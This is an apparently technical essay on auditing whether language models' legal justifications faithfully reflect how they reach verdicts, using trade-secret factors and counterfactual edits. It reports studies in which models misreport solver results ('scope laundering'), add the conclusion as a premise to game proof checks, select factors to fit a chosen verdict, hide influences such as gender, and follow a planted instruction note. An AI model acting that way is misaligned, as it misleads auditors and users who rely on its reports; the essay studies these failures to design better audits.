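If a model can't reliably combine factors F4, F6 and F10, a program can combine them without changing anything else. But if the model has been deciding from the record, and the factors it lists don't determine its verdict, the program replaces its way of deciding with a different one, and the verdicts may get worse.

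### Letting a program derive the verdict

In the legal version of this design, a language model ascribes the factors and a program like IBP derives the verdict from precedents. The closest recent example, *Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026), instead uses a statute, a Dutch rule that lets an insolvency practitioner undo transactions that harmed a bankrupt debtor's creditors. Boven and colleagues wrote the rule as a program by hand, with help from lawyers. A language model reads the facts and supplies the program with dates and true-or-false inputs, such as whether the transaction was voluntary and whether the debtor knew it would harm creditors.

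On ten test cases, the three models tested led to the right verdict in six or seven. The models were good at deciding whether a transaction was voluntary, with F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.89, but scored only 0.10 to 0.25 on the inputs about knowledge. Ten cases are too few for a firm estimate, and most came from a journal that selects cases for their legal interest, so they were probably harder than usual. In one case, all three models found the debtor's knowledge unproven, but the court had treated it as established because the other side had not disputed it enough, which would have been hard to infer from the facts supplied.

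The program guaranteed that the verdict followed from the inputs, but not that the model's written explanation did. One model wrote that the law presumed knowledge because a 2005 transaction took place within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy. The program compared the dates and correctly refused to apply the presumption, but the model's explanation didn't change. An auditor should therefore read the program's trace and treat any accompanying prose as a separate claim.

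The reasons a model gives for its factor findings may not be what produced them, which was previously the problem with the verdict. Boven and colleagues varied the number of past judgments they gave the models, which visibly changed the explanations but hardly affected the scores. GPT-5.5 found one payment voluntary without seeing any past judgments. When given five, it reached the same finding and cited one in support. A lawyer can check that citation, but the finding did not depend on it.

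Programs do much better when the inputs need little judgement, though few facts in Marlow's case are that clear. In *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026) had a model translate four commercial contracts into executable rules once, then used a small model to select the relevant clause and fill in facts such as a shipment's weight. This gave the right result for 99.5% of 400 test events, compared with 58% to 83% for models that read the contract afresh each time. Both errors came from the small model, which once chose the wrong clause and once left out some facts. Sójka and Kowalczyk work for the company that developed the system.

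### What the restriction costs

Researchers have built the same restriction into neural networks. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network predicts concepts that people have named, and another part computes the final output from those predictions alone. If the concepts were factors, the part that decided Marlow's case would receive only the predicted factors, not the record.

Such a bottleneck can leak. Suppose the network passes F10 on as a probability. Values of 0.61 and 0.64 both mean that a disclosure probably took place, but the small difference could tell the deciding part something else, such as which side usually wins cases like this one. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

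I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, Y is the outcome, C is the true concept and Ĉ is the network's version of it. The network's version of F10 then reveals more about who wins than the real presence of F10 does. Allowing only the values "present" and "absent" helps, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that leakage still occurs in a weaker form.

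Leakage depends on the model's design. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that shuffles the concepts. A network that relies on their meaning should then do no better than chance. In the paper's image tests, one design leaked strongly because its final part read information from continuous concept values, while the paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

The loss of accuracy depends largely on the list of concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same accuracy on text classification as a model without a bottleneck. *Chat-CBM* (2025) replaces the final part of the network with a language model that takes the concepts as words. This prevents leakage, according to the paper, but limits the system when the list of concepts is incomplete. CATO's list is incomplete because F10 does not record how many outsiders learned the secret.

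Methods that turn reasoning into executable logic avoid a fixed list, because the language model writes the concepts and rules itself. *Logic-LM* (2023) had a model translate a problem into symbols and a solver work out the answer. Its guarantee of faithful reasoning holds only if the translation is correct. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, measured how often that condition fails on real nondisclosure agreements. Five models had to decide whether a clause entailed a statement, contradicted it or did neither. Each model answered directly, then translated the texts into logic and answered from its translation. A solver also answered from the same translation. These are the accuracies:

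| Model | Direct answer | Model's answer from its translation | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

The solver scored 5 to 21 points lower than the model did on the same translation, although the researchers had relabelled the examples by strict logic, which should have favoured the solver. For every model except Claude, some of the code still would not run after three repair attempts. Many translations also lacked an assumption that the answer needed or added one that the contract did not support.

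Wang and colleagues had prompted the models to classify each example by running the solver. The models scored higher, but they often reported that a clause entailed or contradicted a statement when the solver had returned neither. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", because an informal judgement appears to have come from a formal proof. An auditor who wants a program to derive the verdict therefore has to run the program rather than accept a model's report of what it returned.

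### Choosing the factors to fit the verdict

Even a perfect program leaves the model free to choose what goes into it. Suppose a model settles on a winner while processing Marlow's record and only then lists the factors. With Precedents A and B as its only cases, IBP would respond to the possible lists as follows:

| Factors listed | Factor left out | IBP's result |
|---|---|---|
| F4, F6, F10, F16 | None | Abstains |
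| F4, F6, F16 | F10, disclosed to outsiders | Marlow wins |
| F6, F10, F16 | F4, agreed not to disclose | Dent wins |

The model can get either verdict by leaving out one factor. If it omits F10, every factor it lists is in the record, the verdict agrees with both precedents, and IBP's trace accurately describes the computation. The verdict also passes the editing test, because restoring F10 makes IBP abstain. Only a comparison with the record exposes the omission, and even then the model could generate an argument that F10 does not apply. The list now encodes the verdict, much like a leaking concept.

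*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looked for similar behaviour in logic problems. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated English premises into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs, and tried to prove a conclusion from them. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the translated premises but not that the translation is accurate. The paper found no systematic cheating when the models wrote the translation and the proof together. They usually reported failure when they could not find a proof, even after a prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

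Separating translation from proof made things worse. The researchers locked the translation first and told the model not to change it while writing the proof. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added a premise anyway, most often the conclusion it was supposed to prove. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this, but sometimes mistranslated a premise at the start. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it had won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already referred to the last Olympics, which made the proof trivial, as the model wrote in its reasoning that it would.

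Adding or dropping a factor after seeing which verdict the list supports would be the equivalent of GPT-5's behaviour. An auditor can catch that by saving the first list and comparing it with the final one. Leaving F10 out from the start is more like DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation. Kim and colleagues found that a second language model could miss it when checking the work.

A general impression can also influence separate findings without a deliberate plan, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in twelve language models that scored essays on several traits. After adjustment for essay quality, the models' scores on different traits still had an average correlation of 0.264. Trained human raters showed almost no halo on one set of essays and about as much as the models on another. If factor ascription works similarly, a model that favours Marlow might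 be more likely to count the locked cabinet as a security measure and to discount the suppliers.

This complicates another common check. Where no fixed rule links a model's findings to its verdict, researchers can fit a formula to the findings and measure how well it predicts the verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a measure for models that grade other models' answers. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports results from 0.10 to 0.74, where 1 means that the scores on the separate criteria fully account for the overall verdict. A low figure shows that something outside the criteria affected the verdict. A high figure is ambiguous, because a model that chose its scores to suit the verdict would also get one.

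Training could make the problem worse. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes research in which training a network jointly on its concepts and its final task caused significant leakage. Similarly, rewarding a language model for the verdicts that IBP derived from its lists would reward whichever factors produced the desired verdict, whether or not they were in the record. Training the model only on the accuracy of each factor would be safer.

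Asking about each factor separately may also help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its language models judge one criterion at a time, following earlier work that recommends this to avoid halo effects. For CATO, that would mean 26 questions, each defining one factor without mentioning a verdict. This would make it harder for the model to coordinate its answers, but every question would include the same record, which could create the same impression of who deserved to win.

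Another option is to have models with opposing roles draw up the lists. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a system for criminal cases in which one model acts for the prosecution and another for the defence, and each extracts the facts independently before a solver applies the law. A model acting for Dent would be unlikely to leave out the suppliers, and one acting for Marlow would be unlikely to leave out the promise. The combined list would probably contain too many factors, so before running the program somebody would have to rule on those that only one side had listed and give reasons.

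## Whether the verdict follows when the facts or the law are changed

To test whether a verdict depends on the facts, the auditor has to edit the case record and run the model again from the start. Editing the model's list of factors can only show whether the verdict depends on the list. In Case Y, the auditor deletes the passage about the two suppliers, which is the only support for F10 (disclosed to outsiders), and changes nothing else. If the model first found for Dent because of the disclosure, it should now find for Marlow. If Dent still wins, the disclosure was not necessary to the verdict, and the new verdict also contradicts Precedent A.

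### What a stated reason predicts

The reason model turns a justification into a prediction for every such edit. The auditor adds the model's decision on Case Y to Precedents A and B, then treats each edited record as a new case:

| Factor deleted from the record | If Dent first won on F10 | If Marlow first won on F4 |
|---|---|---|
| F4, Dent's promise | Dent still wins | Dent now wins |
| F6, security measures | Dent still wins | Marlow still wins |
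| F10, disclosure to suppliers | Marlow now wins | Marlow still wins |
| F16, the chemist | Dent still wins | Marlow still wins |

The two precedents alone determine the expected verdicts in the rows for F4 and F10, and the model's first decision determines the others. For instance, if Dent won on F10 alone, the model ranked the disclosure above the promise and the security measures together, so Dent should still win without the chemist. In each column, only deleting the stated reason should change the verdict.

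A vaguer justification supports fewer predictions. If the model cites both F4 and F6 for Marlow, it has not claimed that either factor is enough on its own, and once F6 is deleted the precedents allow both verdicts.

Factors, unlike prose reasons, also give the auditor a basis for predicting which way an addition could move the verdict. If the auditor adds a sentence that supports F21 (knew information was confidential), a verdict for Marlow must stand, but a verdict for Dent may change.

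The factor list also shows which edits should have no effect, such as changing Dent's gender or the colour of the paint. These edits serve as a control, because a model can return different verdicts even on an unchanged record. The auditor therefore needs to run each version several times. The standard error of the share of runs that Dent wins can reach 29 percentage points with three runs, but is at most about 7 with 50.

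### Relevant and irrelevant edits in legal cases

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, made edits that should matter and edits that should not to Chinese criminal cases, using the elements of each offence to tell them apart. Changing an intentional act to a negligent one should change the applicable statute, but rewording the facts or adding an irrelevant expert's opinion should not.

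When the facts changed in ways that mattered, GPT-5.2 changed its predicted statutes 74% of the time. When the researchers added misleading material that should not have mattered, it kept its prediction only 6% of the time. The researchers' own system, LexGuard, uses a logic solver to check the model's proposals against formal versions of the statutes. It changed its prediction 84% of the time in the first test and kept it 26% of the time in the second.

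The 74% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the published formula counts any change of prediction, right or wrong. A model that gave a new answer every time would score 100%. Performance on ordinary records may be better than the 6% suggests, since the added material included fabricated authorities and instructions to reach a particular verdict. A factor-based test would count a change as correct only if the verdict moved towards the side that the edit helped.

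*LLMs on Trial* (2025) concentrates on edits that should not affect the verdict. The study located the "trigger sentences" in real judicial documents that revealed a characteristic such as a party's gender, and changed as little of the surrounding text as possible. It put each version to the model as a separate query so that the model could not compare them. An auditor of Marlow's case should do the same, because a model that sees the records with and without the suppliers side by side can easily infer what is being tested.

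The closest test to the one proposed here is FACET, which Venkateshwar Reddy Jambula published in 2026. It changes the facts of US tort cases and checks whether models then attribute their decisions to different factors. According to *Cited but Not Consulted*, the attributions changed as they should for moderately canonical factors but not for highly canonical ones. This may be because models recite a doctrine's best-known factors whatever the facts. If so, an auditor should be especially careful with F6, since security measures are among the first things that accounts of trade-secret law mention.

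### Changing the law and keeping the facts

A verdict should also respond to changes in the law. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth tested seven open models, with 8 billion to 70 billion weights, on four legal benchmarks. They kept the facts of each case fixed and replaced the legal authority. For example, they asked whether the facts violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, which prohibits torture.

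The models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of their answers, which is unsurprising because the prompts told them to name one. Their verdicts changed much less reliably, at rates of 30% to 77% on the human rights cases and a set of US Supreme Court cases, 43% to 50% on confidentiality contracts, and 0% to 22% on CaseHOLD, where a model chooses the holding that a US court attributed to a precedent.

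None of these rates means much without a baseline, since two articles can properly lead to the same verdict and a model may change its answer for no good reason. The researchers therefore ran several comparisons on the human rights cases. In one, they reworded the question without changing its meaning. In another, they replaced the article with a placeholder that had no legal standing. They also repeated the original test on cases where the court had found a violation of exactly one of the two articles, so that a correct model had to change its verdict. These are the percentages of verdicts that changed:

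| Model | Reworded question | Placeholder authority | Other article | Other article, correct verdict differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.8 | 51.7 | 31.0 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3 | 46.4 | 58.6 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 17.9 | 40.7 | 21.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 36.7 | 43.3 |

In every model, changing the article affected the verdicts more than rewording the question did, so the verdicts depended to some extent on the law. But in 47% to 79% of these cases (last column), the model gave the same verdict under both articles, and one of the two had to be wrong.

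A wrong verdict may still be faithful, because the model may have tried to apply Article 3 and misunderstood it. Llama-3-8B changed its verdict least often in the last column, and it was also right only 48% of the time under Article 8, about what guessing would achieve. With only 30 cases per condition, the 95% interval for Llama-3.1-8B's 58.6% runs from 41% to 76%, and most differences between models could be chance.

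A more basic problem is that changing the article also changes the question, for example from privacy to torture, so a changed verdict does not show that the model applied the article's text. The CaseHOLD test avoids this by replacing only the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe". But the surrounding text and the correct holding stay the same, so a good model has no reason to change its answer, and a low rate of changed answers is hardly a fault.

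Precedents described by factors allow a cleaner test. The auditor starts with the version of Marlow's record that omits the suppliers, which has factors matching those of Precedent A, and then rewrites Precedent A so that the defendant won because of F16. The parties, the facts and the question stay the same, but the required verdict changes from Marlow to Dent. Renaming Precedent A should not change the verdict. If the model still finds for Marlow after the rewrite, perhaps because the new precedent conflicts with the trade-secret law in its training data, the auditor learns that the verdict does not depend on the precedents supplied.

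The researchers also added a fake "registry note" to the human rights cases, instructing the model to find a violation. Between 73% and 96% of the verdicts did so. Many of those verdicts would have been the same without the note, which changed only 18.5% to 41.4% of them. For Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the share changed by the note was less than four percentage points higher than the share changed by rewording the question. For Qwen3-8B, it was three times as high.

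### Comparing effects with explanations

Outside law, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a way to score explanations against the results of such edits. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of trials, citing age, skills and personal traits. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of trials, and none of its explanations mentioned gender.

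Their method breaks each question into concepts, such as the candidates' ages. A second language model edits one concept at a time, and the researchers calculate three quantities:

- *Causal effect* = the average of D<sub>KL</sub>(P<sub>edited</sub> ‖ P<sub>original</sub>) over the edits to a concept. P is the distribution of the model's answers, and D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another.
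- *Explanation-implied effect* = the proportion of explanations that present the concept as an influence.
- *Faithfulness* = the correlation between the two effects across the concepts in a question.

The researchers tested three models on 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. They collected 50 answers to each version of a question. The faithfulness scores, with 90% intervals, were:

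| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals are too wide to rank these models, which are now old. The individual cases in *Walk the Talk?* are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but no explanation mentioned it. Nearly all of them mentioned the patient's vital signs and refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.10 or less. In another question, a rich man and a low-income man were helping with a bake sale, and the models had to say who was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose, citing the question's ambiguity. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, it often chose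 one of them. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered GPT-4o's safety training, but its explanations never mentioned this.

A legal audit could use the same comparison, but it should keep the direction of a change, which this measure of causal effect discards. Suppose Dent wins half the runs on Marlow's full record. If deleting the suppliers reduces Dent's share to 10%, the effect is 0.37. If the deletion raises it to 90%, the effect is also 0.37, although removing a weakness in Marlow's case should never help Dent. An explanation that cited F10 would get the same credit under the correlation in both situations.

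An auditor could also ask the model which fact mattered most, but the following result gives no reason to accept its answer in place of changing the facts and checking the verdict. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B sets of conflicting documents on 200 controversial questions and asked which document's removal would most change its decision. The model named the right document for 26% of the questions. With about nine documents per question, guessing would have been right about 11% of the time. In the wider dataset, the documents reversed this model's answer on only 12% of questions, so even the most influential document may often have mattered little.

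### Deleting one factor and nothing else

All these tests assume that someone can change one thing without disturbing the rest. Matton and colleagues state this assumption. In the medical questions, they only removed concepts rather than changing their values, because it was hard to say what a slightly different clinical value should imply.

*PROSE* (2026), which studies bias towards guilty verdicts, uses a model to edit its criminal cases under detailed rules. The model may change only one element of the offence. If the defendant committed the same crime several times, the change must cover every act that could support the charge. The model must also replace any sentence that contradicts the new facts, and it may not add new people, places or harms.

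Edits to Marlow's record would need similar care. Deleting one supplier leaves the other, so F10 still applies. F6 rests on both the locked cabinet and the limit of three employees, so deleting only the cabinet weakens the factor without removing it. The promise is even harder to test, because it could support F21 as well as F4, and F4 itself bears on two issues. A changed verdict would show that the promise mattered but not which of these roles it played.

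Some factors cannot vary independently. F12 (outsider disclosures restricted) can apply only if the record includes disclosures to outsiders, and an auditor who adds F19 (no security measures) has to remove F6 (security measures).

The auditor can also remove the disclosure to the suppliers in two ways. Deleting the passage leaves a record that doesn't mention outsiders, while replacing it with a statement that Marlow showed the formula to nobody outside the company adds a new fact in Marlow's favour. CATO's list of factors is the same for both versions, since neither contains F10. Running the model on both would show whether it draws conclusions from the silence.

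Factor ascription provides a check that free-text editing lacks. Someone who has not seen the original record can list the factors in the edited one. If that list differs from the original's by more than the intended factor, the auditor should discard the edit. This check does not catch changes in tone or emphasis, so it also helps to delete an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as the one about Dent's visitor's badge, and compare the results.

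Editing one factor at a time, even perfectly, misses some influences. It would do so in *Boeing*, where either of two findings was enough for misappropriation. If a model treats either the promise or the cabinet as enough for secrecy, only deleting both will reverse the verdict. Only testing every combination of factors would catch all such influences. Case Y has four factors, which give 16 combinations. At 50 runs each, that is 800 runs, which is feasible. Ten factors would give 1,024 combinations, and an auditor might test only the 45 pairs.

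### Which factors to test

An auditor short of time might test only the factors that the model cites. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, show why this is a mistake if anyone rewards models for passing the audit. In their set-up, a model reports how much each factor influenced its answer, as a number p between 0 and 1. The auditor edits the factor n times and records how often the answer changes. The penalty is the squared difference between the report and this measured rate. If the true rate is Δ, the expected penalty is

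(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The second term comes from measurement noise and applies even to truthful reports. Suppose deleting the suppliers would change the verdict half the time and the auditor tests each factor with three edits. A truthful report of 0.5 receives an average penalty of 0.083. A false report of 0 receives an average penalty of 0.333 if the auditor tests the factor, but no penalty if the auditor tests only factors with positive reports. Under that second rule, the model minimizes its penalty by reporting that no factor mattered.

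The remedy is to choose some tests without looking at the report. In a simulation where the auditor favoured factors reported as important, an agent that maximised its score reported 36.9% of factors as having no influence. When the auditor reserved a tenth of the tests for factors chosen independently of the report, about 98% of the agent's reports were truthful. Real language models followed the same incentives when the prompt listed the expected payoff of each report, but much less when the prompt only described the rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the problem as a risk for future training more than a behaviour of current models. Random tests can also reveal that a factor missing from the justification, such as the chemist, influenced the verdict.

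### Training models to report what mattered

The results of these edits can also serve as training data. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models on the relations between their answers to different inputs, as well as on each answer separately. Some edits should leave the answer unchanged, while others should change it in a specified way. A model's description of its own behaviour should also match what it does. They warn that a model can achieve consistency trivially, so training must also reward correct answers. For example, a model that always found for the plaintiff would pass every test with irrelevant edits.

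If a model cites the disclosure but still finds for Dent when the disclosure is removed, training can make its explanation match its behaviour by changing either the stated reason or the verdict. Only changing the stated reason gives an auditor more information about how the model already decides.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) took that approach in *Did the Model Use That?*. They gave models trivia and exam questions together with a suggested answer, and asked them to end with a statement of what they had relied on. A suggestion counted as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer in at most one of four runs without it. They scored models on balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.50. This is the average of how often a model credited influential suggestions and how often it left out the others.

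Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine credited only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but also 65% of those that had made no difference. The researchers then trained four smaller open models on the models' own responses, replacing only the final statement with one that matched the test results. Their scores rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. The improvement was smaller but still clear when the answer agreed with the suggestion, where a reader could not tell from the agreement alone whether the suggestion had changed the answer.

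Training the chain of thought instead did not help people reading the answer. One model learned to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, and its reasoning scored 0.74, but the score for its final statement stayed at 0.50.

The training also transferred unevenly. A model trained only on users' suggestions got worse at reporting the influence of a software tool's output, falling from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information carried over to some new kinds, but barely to notes in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions. More encouragingly, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that two models trained to predict how edits would change their behaviour also improved substantially in a separate test with planted hints. Neither result establishes that a model could learn to report the influence of F10, which is a fact about the case and does not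 state an answer.

Training can also change the behaviour that the labels describe. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards explanations for including influential factors and omitting others, but it measures influence only once, before training. The paper acknowledges that some of the improvement may come from decisions drifting towards the old labels. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a trained model's explanations fit its current behaviour better than its original behaviour, even though the labels stay fixed. That is reassuring, but an auditor can avoid relying on it by repeating the edits on the trained model. Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend that, where the stakes are high, a model's statements about its influences should supplement such reruns, not replace them.

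## Reading factors from a model's internal activations

If an auditor deletes the chemist from Marlow's record and the verdict stays the same, the chemist was not necessary to the verdict. But the auditor still can't tell whether the model overlooked the chemist or noticed the fact and gave it little weight. Overlooking it would be an error in factor ascription. Giving it little weight might be defensible, even though the justification failed to mention that judgment. The auditor might be able to distinguish the two by looking for the factor in the model's internal activations.

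### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and its activations form a long list of numbers, or vector, for every token at each layer. Besides predicting a model's answer or following a developing legal verdict, as in *Cited but Not Consulted*, a probe can look for a factor. A linear probe computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the activation vector, and w and b are weights that researchers fit using passages with known labels. A high score predicts that the passage contains the factor. Only the probe learns from the labels, and the language model stays as it was.

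Because a probe combines thousands of numbers, its score is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder breaks the vector into parts that people can inspect one at a time:

h ≈ c + f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + …

Here c is a constant vector, each d<sub>i</sub> is a learned direction called a feature, and f<sub>i</sub> is the strength of that feature for a given token. An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, but only a small number are active for any one token. The autoencoder learns these features without legal labels, so researchers must then check whether any of them corresponds to a factor.

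### Finding CATO's factors

Zhang and Ashley searched for all 26 of CATO's factors in three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. They used their generated passages, 6,992 that expressed factors and 901 that expressed none. The passages' labels had proved largely accurate when people audited a sample. They fit the probes on about half the passages and tested them on the rest. For each passage, they averaged the activations over its tokens at three depths, roughly a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the layers.

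They scored each readout by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the factor scores higher than a randomly chosen passage without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

With the full activations, every factor reached an AUC of at least 0.998 in every model. The table shows how well the readout performed when limited to a few features, averaged over the 26 factors at the middle depth.

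| Features used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen at random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| Best single feature | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Best five features | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

At each factor's best depth, single features scored from 0.86 for F14 (restricted materials used) in Qwen3-1.7B to 1.00 for F26 (deception) in Qwen3-8B. Using five features instead of one raised that lowest score to 0.97. The researchers picked the best depth using the test passages, which slightly inflates these scores, but the next-best depth typically scored only about 0.01 lower.

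AUC measures ranking, whereas an auditor needs a yes or no for each factor. A readout with an AUC of 0.95 might detect 85% of the factors present and wrongly report 10% of those absent. Marlow's case lacks 22 of the 26 factors, so such readouts would wrongly report about two of them. Zhang and Ashley recommend that future studies also report errors at fixed thresholds.

### One feature for two factors

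In Qwen3-1.7B, the best single feature for F16, that the information could be reverse-engineered, was also the best for F25, that the defendant actually reverse-engineered it. Dent never analysed a tin of the paint, so F25 does not apply to Case Y. F16 is a weak point about the formula's value, whereas F25 would mean that Dent had obtained the formula lawfully. If F25 were added to Case Y, it would be the only factor on use and on improper means, so Dent would win both issues under IBP, and therefore the case.

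This confusion barely lowers AUC. Only about one in 28 of the test passages without F25 expresses F16, so a feature that could not distinguish the two factors at all would lose only about 0.02. The full activations scored at least 0.998 for F25, so they must separate the two factors much better than chance. The confusion may therefore come from reading a single feature rather than from the model itself. An auditor who relied on that feature could wrongly conclude that the model had mistaken a possibility for an act.

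In both the larger Qwen model and the Gemma model, the best feature for F16 was different from the best feature for F25. But in each model, the same feature was best for both F24 (obtainable elsewhere) and F27 (disclosed in a public forum). The open-source version of IBP treats F27, but not F24, as a knock-out factor, so confusing the two could also change a verdict.

### Wording or facts

Words and word pairs alone were almost enough to tell these passages apart, so the probes may have detected typical wording rather than the models' recognition of the legal pattern behind it. Two of the four example passages that Zhang and Ashley print for F19 (no security measures) share an identical sentence. Zhang and Ashley propose testing with passages that change the facts but keep the wording, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures.

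*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) shows how much surface cues can contribute to a probe's accuracy. The researchers studied 50 language models that judge other models' answers, using a benchmark where the worse of two answers looks better. The models' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, and probes on their activations agreed 84.6% of the time. But always preferring the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes scored 68.6%. They had lost nearly half of their advantage over guessing but were still well above the 50.7% that probes achieved with shuffled labels. The same correction would be harder for factors, because a passage can hardly express F4 without mentioning an agreement.

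Real case records pose further problems because they are longer and mix several factors. Averaging activations over a long record could obscure the one sentence about the suppliers. A record might also contain Dent's denial that he signed anything, which uses much the same words as an account of his signing.

Most importantly, the three models only processed passages and did not make any decisions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe can read a property that the model's later layers never use. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a probe can decode some information, that changing the activations changes the output, and that the model used the information to reach its own verdict. Zhang and Ashley have established only the first claim for CATO's factors.

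### Comparing stated and internal factors

Zhang and Ashley suggest that researchers could next check whether a factor missing from a model's summary is also missing from its activations, and could suppress or amplify a feature to see whether the output changes. These suggestions form a two-stage experiment when applied to a justification in factor form.

In the first stage, the model processes Marlow's record and returns a verdict with a list of factors. The auditor compares the list with readouts that come from the record alone, before the model writes anything, since a model that has just written "F16" will naturally have F16 in its activations. For the chemist, there are four possible results:

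| | Readout detects F16 | Readout does not detect F16 |
|---|---|---|
| **Model lists F16** | The model registered the chemist and reported it | The readout missed F16, or the model added it while writing |
| **Model omits F16** | The model registered the chemist but left it out | The model overlooked the chemist, or the readout missed F16 |

The second stage tests whether the factor affected the verdict. To suppress a feature, the auditor subtracts its contribution from the activations and lets the model continue from there:

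h′ = h − f<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>

To amplify the factor, the auditor adds a multiple of d<sub>i</sub> instead. The reason model predicts the results of these changes as it does for edits to the record. If Dent won because of the disclosure (F10), suppressing that factor should make Marlow win.

The auditor also needs controls. Suppressing random features of similar strength shows how easily any disturbance changes the verdict, and repeating the readouts for the other factors shows whether the edit disturbed them too.

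Dent's promise supports F4 and arguably F21 (knew information was confidential), so deleting it from the record removes both factors. Zhang and Ashley found different best features for F4 and F21 in all three models. If those features really are separate, an auditor could suppress one factor's feature and leave the other factor in place.

### Causal tests on other concepts

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work to this experiment. The researchers had four models classify news articles and legal documents and explain each answer. Another model identified the concepts named in each explanation. The researchers then subtracted each concept's direction from the activations in increasing amounts and measured whether the probability of the original answer changed. Depending on the model, 53% to 95% of the named concepts had an effect on the legal documents when the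 classification was right, and 32% to 84% when it was wrong.

These percentages count any statistically significant effect, however small. The published formula also counts a concept when erasing it makes the answer more probable, presumably because of a sign error. The score covers only concepts the explanation names, so a justification would not score lower for leaving out the chemist.

Bhan and colleagues also compared stated and internal reasoning without changing anything, similar to the first stage above. They asked questions that involve an intermediate step, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from, where the step is identifying Ingmar Bergman. In 69% of the cases where their largest model answered correctly, its activations contained the intermediate name given in its explanation. In the remaining cases, the model may have reached the answer by a shortcut,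 or the method may have failed to find the name.

Internal edits can also expose influences that no explanation mentions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen job applicants whose CVs differed only in signs of race or gender. When the prompt included realistic details about the employer, interview rates favoured Black and female applicants by up to 12%. In 63 cases where changing the sign of race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its reasoning never mentioned either. Karvonen and Marks then neutralised the activation directions for race and gender in four open models, and the gaps fell below 2.5%.

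The researchers found those directions using synthetic examples, but the edits also worked on real CVs, which is encouraging for an approach that starts from generated passages. However, they searched the reasoning of commercial models and edited the activations of open ones, so they did not run both tests on any one model.

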